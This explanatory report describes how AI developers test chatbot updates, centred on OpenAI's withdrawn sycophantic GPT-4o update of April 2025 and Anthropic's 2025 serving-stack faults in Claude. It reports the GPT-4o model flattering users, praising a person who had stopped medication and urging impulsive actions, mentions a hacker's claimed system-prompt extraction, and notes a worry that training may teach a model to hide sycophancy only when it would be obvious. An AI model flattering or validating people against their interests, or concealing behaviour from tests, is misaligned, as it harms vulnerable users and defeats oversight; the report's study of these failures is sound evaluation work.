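# How AI Developers Test and Monitor Chatbots for Unintended Behaviour Changes

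## What is a deployment regression, and how is a chatbot checked before release?

A deployment regression occurs when a developer changes part of a released AI system and unintentionally makes its behaviour worse. This report covers chatbots and coding assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Each is built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers change these systems many times a year. They expect most of these changes to be improvements, but some make the product worse, and users may notice before the company does.

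The term comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Yuqing Xie and colleagues applied this practice to language models by counting "negative flips", the cases in a fixed test set that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from Qwen, a family of openly available models. When asked about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but its successor Qwen3 answered the howler monkey.

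An average score can hide such losses. Suppose an old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one answers 750. The new version may have gained 90 correct answers and lost 40, which makes it worse for anyone who relied on one of those 40. Xie and colleagues divide the 40 lost answers by all 1,000 questions, which gives a negative flip rate of 4%. Sheng and Lu divide by the 700 questions the old version got right, which gives 5.7%.

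Much of what matters in a chatbot has no right answer to flip: its tone, say, or its readiness to refuse. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, offer a definition that covers these too. Let B(M) be the measured rate of some behaviour in version M. A behavioural shift has occurred when

|B(new) − B(old)| > ε,

where ε is a threshold that depends on the behaviour and on what is at stake. In their made-up example, a medical assistant advises people with urgent symptoms to call for help 90% of the time, and after a change to its prompt only 20% of the time. With ε at 10 percentage points, that is plainly a shift. The formula is neutral about direction and intent, so a deployment regression is the special case of a shift for the worse that the developer did not mean to cause. There is also a practical catch, which is that somebody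 has to measure B. A company that has no test for flattery cannot see flattery rise, however low it would have set the threshold.

### What does not count

Developers sometimes ship a version that they know to be worse at something. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a safety report, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), that disclosed "light regressions" in one variant on harassing, hateful and sexual content. Although OpenAI called these regressions, it had measured them beforehand and launched anyway, so they were a known trade-off. In another common trade-off, which researchers call the alignment tax, training a model to behave well can lower its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes the alignment tax from update regression, which concerns a model's performance on the same task before and after an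 update.

Ordinary variation is harder to rule out. A chatbot normally picks each word partly at random, so the same system can give two people different answers to the same question on the same day. Answers can differ even with the randomness switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which they sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one large model 1,000 times, at a setting where the model always takes the most probable word. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 word fragments, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The cause was server load. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. A server handles requests in batches, and the size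 of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. Occasionally the tiny difference changes which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the texts differ from that point on. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

One bad answer is therefore no evidence of a regression, and one bad test run is weak evidence. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two Meta models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, about 2,000 exam questions ten times each and compared the results with the usual single run. The single run marked 329 questions as changed, but the repeated test found no change beyond noise for 83 of them. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the repeated test marked as changed. Cacioli published the code and data, so anyone can check these counts. Both models are far smaller than the ones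 behind commercial chatbots.

Users also hate some changes that the developer intended. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, many customers protested. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that some had used the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back, and according to Heise's *GPT-5 too unfriendly* its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a "warmer" GPT-5. The same launch also contained a real regression, so the company received complaints about both problems at once. GPT-5 used a router, a program that picks which of several models answers each message. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that the router had broken for part of a day, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber".

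Because the definition depends on intent, outsiders often have to rely on the developer to say whether a change was a regression. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does in Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), internal tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic explained the choice in a notice in the product. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it after about five weeks. Meanwhile, a bug was deleting the assistant's record of its own earlier reasoning. Either the change or the bug would have made Claude seem less intelligent to customers.

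### Where a regression can start

Four layers shape every reply, and a developer can change any of them while leaving the others alone. The examples here are invented.

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute how probable each possible next word is. If a company trains its model to give shorter answers, the new version may also start to leave out the warning that two medicines should not be taken together.

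The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's message. Adding the line "be upbeat" could unintentionally lead the chatbot to congratulate a woman who has just lost her job.

The harness is the software around the model that controls how much of the conversation the model receives, which tools it can use, such as web search, and what settings it runs with. Suppose engineers change the harness to drop old messages from long conversations to save money. By mistake, it also drops the opening message, in which the user mentioned a nut allergy, and the chatbot suggests satay for dinner, a dish often served with peanut sauce.

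The last component is the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and turn its probabilities into text. If engineers move some of the traffic to new chips with a faulty rounding step, the chatbot may occasionally get a digit in a phone number wrong, even though the model's weights haven't changed. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic, which runs Claude on three makes of chip, traced a month of degraded answers to faults in its serving stack.

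### How training changes behaviour

Training has the least obvious side effects. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's postmortem of a GPT-4o update it had to withdraw, describes the process. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. In the next stage, called post-training, they first have the model imitate a broad set of good answers, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

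A reward signal is a source of scores. One signal may track whether an answer is correct, and others whether it is safe, helpful or liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on all the signals and how much each one counts. OpenAI's post gives no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while an agreeable, wrong one scores 0.3 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.42. If accuracy counts for 40% and approval for 60%, the agreeable answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards more answers like it. Developers can therefore make a model more agreeable without intending to, by adding a signal or giving an existing one more weight.

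OpenAI also wrote that an update often combines many small adjustments into one model, after its staff have tested each separately. The combined model can misbehave even when each adjustment looks harmless alone, so the finished model also needs to be tested.

### Why one name can cover several behaviours

A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 by rewriting the system prompt. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI updated the model again to make its tone "more measured and grounded".

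Programmers who build on these models can run into the same thing. OpenAI offers them a model name, chat-latest, that refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI warns on its *Chat Latest* page that the model behind the name "will be regularly updated" and recommends a different model for finished products. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists one such switch on 24 June 2026, and OpenAI made another on 7 October. OpenAI announced those changes, but a company can change a default in the harness or move a model to other chips without announcing it. Two users may also see different behaviour on the same afternoon because one of them is in a trial group.

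### The checks, in order

OpenAI's May 2025 postmortem and Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describe how each company tested changes at the time. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, after their checks had missed problems. Most of the sequence below comes from OpenAI's account, except the canary release, which comes from Anthropic's.

A candidate model first goes through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that the company can run without live users. Giving old and new versions the same questions is an easy way to catch lost abilities. OpenAI had sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. In the GPT-5.1 report, OpenAI explained that it had built its safety test sets around conversations that existing models handled badly, so the failure rates on them do not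 represent those in ordinary use. Drops in score can also be due to chance. In its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI noted that most of the drops it found were not statistically significant.

Next, staff who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, spot-check the candidate by talking to it at length and judging whether it seems helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally calls these spot checks "vibe checks". They are meant to catch what automated tests and user statistics miss, especially problems nobody thought to test for. In spring 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though some testers had found that the model felt slightly off, and withdrew it within days.

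Safety evaluations were the checks that could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For models that might be the most capable yet, it tested for the ability to assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. No comparable check could block a model for treating a well-meaning user badly. OpenAI promised in the same post to let general behaviour problems block future launches.

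In red teaming, people inside and outside the company attack the model to test whether known defences hold and to find risks not yet identified. OpenAI counted red teaming among its safety evaluations but reserved it for frontier models and products that brought new kinds of risk. Under that rule, OpenAI could release a routine personality adjustment to a model already in use without red teaming it.

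The next step is an A/B test with real users. OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of them and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This test is meant to show whether users prefer the new version, which no fixed set of prompts can establish, but it does not show whether the new version is good for them. OpenAI did not describe the test as launch-blocking, but good user ratings were the deciding factor in releasing the April 2025 update.

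Changes outside the model can go through different checks. The Anthropic bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning was in the harness, and the change that introduced it passed all the usual software checks: code review by people and automated tools, tests of single components and of the whole program, and use of the product by staff. These checks are good at finding code that crashes, but less good at finding code that runs smoothly while giving the model the wrong input.

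A canary release sends a change to a small group first, so that faults can be found before the change reaches everyone. It is meant to reveal whether something has broken, whereas an A/B test measures which version people prefer. Anthropic said it routinely uses canary groups, along with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, but it did not say which of these could stop a release on their own. OpenAI's post does not describe a separate canary stage. The full release of the GPT-4o update began on a Thursday and was complete the next day.

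After release, monitoring is supposed to catch problems that the earlier checks missed. OpenAI spent the weekend following early usage, internal signals and complaints, and by Sunday it had seen enough to act. It replaced the system prompt that night, since a company can change a prompt much faster than a model. On Monday it began a rollback, returning all users to the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

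To roll back a change, the company must also know which one to undo. OpenAI had one obvious likely cause. In August 2025, Anthropic had several recent changes and a stream of complaints that at first looked like normal variation in user feedback. It had no clear way to connect the complaints to the changes.

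## Why did OpenAI's checks pass a sycophantic update in April 2025?

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed every check that could have blocked it. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and the staff who noticed something odd could not stop the release on their own. Most of what outsiders know comes from two posts by OpenAI and from employees who later spoke to The New York Times. Neither post included test scores, so outsiders cannot check how the update performed.

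### From release to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on 24 April and finished the next day. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, called it the fastest update the company had ever shipped to the main GPT-4o line.

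By the weekend users were complaining about inappropriate praise, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a more worrying exchange, in which a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These are users' own reports, and OpenAI has not said how common such replies were. It did confirm that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

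After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began a 24-hour rollback on Monday 28 April. By late Tuesday, every user had an older version of the model. OpenAI published a short explanation that day and a much longer one on Friday 2 May.

### What went wrong in training

In its short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer post gives a more specific explanation, which OpenAI called an "early assessment". The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user from earlier conversations). Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings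 of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what the primary signal measures or how much weight any signal had.

The invented scores from the previous section show how harmless changes can add up. A blunt, correct answer scored 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and an agreeable, wrong one scored 0.3 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the two answers earn

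blunt: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.9 − 0.5w

agreeable: 0.3(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.3 + 0.6w

The agreeable answer wins once w, the weight on approval, is above about 55%. Suppose w starts at 40% and each of three changes adds 6 points. Any one change raises w to 46%, and the blunt answer still wins. All three together raise it to 58%, and the agreeable answer wins by 0.65 to 0.61. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong.

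Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, has suggested how the thumbs data might have made the model sycophantic. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer, so that they don't have to ask a person every time. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, but one for thumbs data has to learn from single answers that users happened to rate. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thought people click thumbs-down out of frustration, but wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. If users often click it after a compliment, the model can raise its score by complimenting them, which is easier than answering questions better. This is informed guesswork, because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built such a reward model.

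It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In the longer post, OpenAI wrote that the April update had introduced the thumbs signal. This surprised Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these products closely, who pointed out that OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for years. But three days before that post, OpenAI had described thumbs ratings as part of how it teaches its models in general. Both of OpenAI's statements can be true if it had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as to select examples for training.

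The system prompt is another possible cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its instructions before and after the fix. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the earlier version included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the later one an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Pliny's claim is weak evidence by itself, but Georgetown Law quotes McLaughlin as writing on X that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI mentioned the prompt only as part of the fix in its long postmortem. It could separate the effects of the model and the prompt with an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. This would mean comparing the new model running the old prompt with the old model running the new prompt, but OpenAI has published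 no such test.

OpenAI employees told the Times that, after the rollback began, several teams examined what had gone into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This account is consistent with the company's public explanation, but it is simpler and more definite about the main cause.

### What each check found

OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good", but none of the tests in its release process tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the process. OpenAI had also seen cases in which the chatbot's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Lambert noted that a company testing for this before release would have to invent a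 range of users with different histories, and could hardly cover everyone.

The safety evaluations, which dealt mainly with malicious users, did not screen out flattery either. According to the Times, OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

They then gave those few to some users in A/B tests. The winner was a version that employees called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had said only that its A/B tests covered ratings, preferences and "usage patterns", without specifying the daily return rate. People may return because they find a chatbot useful, which is how OpenAI defends the measure, or because it flatters them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

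More fundamentally, the A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test. OpenAI also selected for approval a second time by choosing the most popular of several candidates. It could have seen this overlap between its training and its test without the later experiments on why people prefer agreeable answers.

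Only the hands-on testing, in which some experts sensed that something was off, produced a warning.

### Why the testers lost

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the user ratings, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting the measurements over the testers.

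Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that a company like OpenAI looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them were good for this update. Models often feel strange in ways that are hard to pin down, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. But most of those signals were unrelated to sycophancy. A high mathematics score can't rule out flattery, and a good A/B result may even be a reason for suspicion, because users may prefer a model that flatters them.

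Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 updates make a model noticeably sycophantic. Because users like flattery, 90% of the sycophantic updates do well in the A/B test, compared with 60% of the others. That gives 90 sycophantic updates and 540 others that do well, so the chance that a successful update is sycophantic is about 14%, up from 10% before the test. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 70% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, whatever the A/B result. Of the updates that did well but made testers uneasy, 63 are sycophantic and 108 are not, so the chance rises to 37%.

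At those odds, most updates that worry the testers are fine, and abandoning them all would be wasteful. It would still be worth spending a few days to find out what is bothering the testers. OpenAI could have delayed the update, read a sample of conversations and written a quick test, though it presented its decision as a choice between launching and withholding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued for roughly this approach in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025). He wrote that if the testers say something is wrong, the company must at least find out why before it launches, and that the testers should have a veto unless somebody can persuade them.

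How much authority testers deserve depends on how often they are right, and OpenAI has not published figures on this. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2025) thought that experts might notice subtle changes better than benchmarks or crowds. But she doubted that their judgments of a chatbot's personality would stay stable over time or reliably show how risky an update was.

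### What OpenAI could have known

Sycophancy was a known risk in April 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against it. A researcher had described the danger in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two sets of sycophancy tests that anyone could download.

It is less clear whether those tests would have caught this update. In one of the studies that Georgetown Law describes, researchers used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains, to test whether convincing answers that endorsed a user's mistake could beat correct ones. Many of the April complaints were about gushing praise and emotional validation, which a model could produce without getting any facts wrong. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but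 asked what the tests would have shown.

OpenAI also received warnings from users in March, before it released the April update. Altman and other leaders got a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

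The employees' account conflicts most clearly with OpenAI's on what testers said. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

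These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a formal test result, and a complaint about gushing language is partly a complaint about tone. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The reporters describe the Slack channel before they describe the launch decision, but they don't give its date, and most of these employees are anonymous. If the employees' account is right, the people who approved the launch overruled a fairly specific warning. In that case, a new sycophancy test would not be enough, because the testers had already identified the problem but lacked the authority to act on it. Neither account names the person who made the decision.

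Lambert called the episode a simple training and evaluation error, rejecting the suspicion of some people in the industry that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. People who train chatbot behaviour at several companies had told him that keeping users hooked wasn't "remotely on their radar". The Times reported that by April the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team. Both reports may be accurate, because the people who train a model are not necessarily the people who choose which version to ship. A company that picks the version with the best return rate can end up with a flattering chatbot even if nobody intended to build one.

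### What OpenAI promised to change

The table lists the remedies from OpenAI's two posts, each with the weakness that OpenAI had admitted or that the remedy implies.

| Promised change | Gap it was meant to close |
|---|---|
| Approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as possible reasons to block it | Behaviour problems of this kind could not stop a launch by themselves |
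| Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision | Good user ratings had outweighed the testers' doubts |
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | The offline tests were too narrow, and the A/B tests lacked measurements that could reveal sycophancy |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | The Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI did not check for it before release |
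| Run an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, with volunteers who want to give direct feedback | Users in the A/B test supplied ratings and usage data, which could not explain what felt wrong |
| Announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations | OpenAI had not explained the April changes properly |
| Give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in feedback | Short-term approval had too much influence on training |
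| Adjust training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy | The existing methods had let it through |
| Let users choose between several default personalities | One default could not suit 500 million weekly users |

The most important promise is the first, that OpenAI would block a launch on the basis of qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have been enough to stop it. But the decision is still left to OpenAI's judgment, because the company didn't say how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides when they disagree with the product team.

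The promise about announcements addressed OpenAI's habit of saying little about how its updates changed the model. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that it would like to explain exactly how a new GPT-4o differed from the last one, but that how to measure and describe such differences was still a research problem. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison (2025) complained that the release notes for the March 2025 update consisted of a single tweet, which included fewer emojis among the changes. The entry for 25 April mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations, but not that OpenAI had begun to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings.

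Mowshowitz welcomed most of the list but noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whom he quotes, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The new evaluations might catch the next sycophantic model, but they would leave the cause in place. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI was adding a test for the failure it had just suffered, and asked about failures nobody had tested for yet. He wanted tests for everything in the Model Spec and a serious attempt to imagine what else could go wrong. He added that an alpha phase exposes real users to the model, so it needs to come after the safety checks.

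Adler also expected tests and instructions to have limits. He told Goldman that a developer who tries to train sycophancy out of a model may instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Was three and a half days quick enough?

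Lambert estimated that the episode lasted about three and a half days. He thought OpenAI had handled its response very well, and he was impressed that such failures didn't happen more often, given how little developers know about their models before release. Some faults become visible only when very large numbers of people use a product. OpenAI wrote in its longer post that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems with tone and style.

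On this view, a heavier testing process could do more harm than good, because each extra stage delays improvements as well as faults, and cautious testers will sometimes block a good model. The April update was also meant to be better at science and mathematics. Lambert wondered whether it might have been a far better assistant for most purposes but unsuitable for personal reflection and debate. If so, a veto would have denied most users a better product to protect a minority. But that minority may have included people in a mental health crisis, and average user ratings can rise while a few people are seriously harmed.

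The case for speed is also weaker than the three and a half days suggest. OpenAI exposed all its users to the fault, and they did most of the detecting. A smaller, slower release with better measurements might have revealed the same fault while affecting far fewer users. The rollback also didn't remove the problem completely. OpenAI described the restored model, a March version called GG, as more balanced. But Altman had complained that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included GG. OpenAI could have restored an older version, but it kept GG because the March update had also improved the model's mathematics, science and coding.

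## How did faults in serving software degrade Claude without failing its tests?

In 2025, faults in the software that runs Claude degraded its responses even though the model's weights had not changed. OpenAI's trouble a few months earlier, in April, had come from a change to the model itself. Users began complaining about Claude in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It found three separate faults, none of which its tests had caught. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own postmortem, which gives dates and shares of traffic but no test scores.

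Anthropic sells Claude directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, and wants users to get equally good answers on all three. Two of the three faults were in the step that turns the model's probabilities into text.

### From probabilities to words

The sampler is the software that uses the model's probabilities to pick each token (word or word fragment). Three settings control the choice.

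Temperature, T, makes the sampler more or less adventurous. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 favours the most probable tokens, and at 0 the sampler always picks the most probable one. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p. Anthropic typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999, which excludes nonsensical tokens with very low probabilities.

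Suppose a model is continuing "The opposite of hot is", and only five tokens could come next. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each column applies one setting by itself.

| Token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.99 | Top-p, but the software loses "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 80% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 80.4% | – |
| cool | 12% | 2.2% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 61.5% |
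| warm | 5% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 25.6% |
| ice | 2.5% | 0.1% | – | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| hat | 0.5% | under 0.1% | – | – | – |

Top-p removes only "hat", because the first three tokens add up to 97% and "ice" brings the total to 99.5%. In the last column, the model still correctly gives "cold" the highest probability, but the user can never see that word.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

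Two kinds of chip can give different answers even without a fault. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. In the Feynman test described earlier, that order changed with the batch size, and it can also change with the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that software libraries choose a different multiplication routine for each type of GPU, and that NVIDIA's specialised matrix units round in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

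Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In one example, two runs on the same question diverged at a single word. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Because a model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely token, the first run chose "know" and the second chose "have".

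For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three answers on a contest of only 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, its scores varied by about 1 point. An engineer who sees two platforms give different answers, or even slightly different scores, can't conclude that either is broken.

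### Three faults in a month

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary requests to servers that the company was preparing for contexts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

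Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. Anthropic did not explain why a server set up for long contexts gave worse answers to short requests.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. An answer to a question in English might have the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change.

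The third fault also reached users in the last week of August. On some requests, the sampler dropped the most probable token, as in the last column of the table. Anthropic confirmed this in Claude Haiku 3.5, its small model, and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

OpenAI had dealt with a similar but more obvious fault 18 months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation introduced on 20 February 2024 made the software choose slightly wrong numbers when picking tokens on certain GPU configurations, so ChatGPT produced nonsensical strings of words. Seven minutes after announcing an investigation, OpenAI said it had identified the problem. It reported normal service about seven and a half hours later.

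### How a repair exposed the third fault

The history of Anthropic's third fault goes back to December 2024, and involves two bugs, one of which had been hiding the other.

1. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Engineers added a workaround for that case without yet knowing the cause.

2. In August 2025 they found the cause. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, was converting some of the operations to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. Steps that should have agreed on the top token were therefore comparing different numbers. For example, the 16-bit format stores 0.8 as about 0.8008. If one step sets a cut-off at 0.8008 and the next compares it with a more precise 0.8000, the top token fails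 to reach a cut-off based on its own probability.

3. Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed to have nothing left to do. The postmortem dates the release of the new code to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another.

4. The new code relied on an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens across the many chips that share one model. It saves time by tolerating mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they should hardly matter. But the compiler had a second, deeper bug, which made the operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The old workaround had been masking this bug, and now nothing did.

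This bug was difficult to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. When Anthropic's engineers ran the operation on ordinary processors, they got correct results.

Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that matched the bug. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

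Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, listed two resolved faults on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the entry for the second on 12 September. The log never described the stray characters, although Anthropic had rolled back the change that caused them a week before the first notice. Customers learned about that fault from the postmortem on 17 September.

### Why the checks missed them

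Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if the sampler makes Claude write "12 × 8 = 94" halfway through a problem, Claude may correct itself a line later and still reach the right answer. A benchmark that marks only the final answer records a success, but a person reading the whole response sees the mistake. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary enough by chance to hide a small drop.

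Spot checks were unlikely to find the routing fault, because at first only 1 request in 125 went to the wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Imagine 1,000 users who each send 20 messages in a single conversation, with 0.8% of all messages, or 160, going to the wrong servers. If the software scattered those messages at random, about 148 users would get at least one. If each conversation stayed on the server where it began, eight users would get all 160, and the other 992 would see nothing wrong. Real routing was somewhere between these extremes. Some customers could therefore get repeated bad responses while most others, and an engineer trying to verify the complaints, saw no problem.

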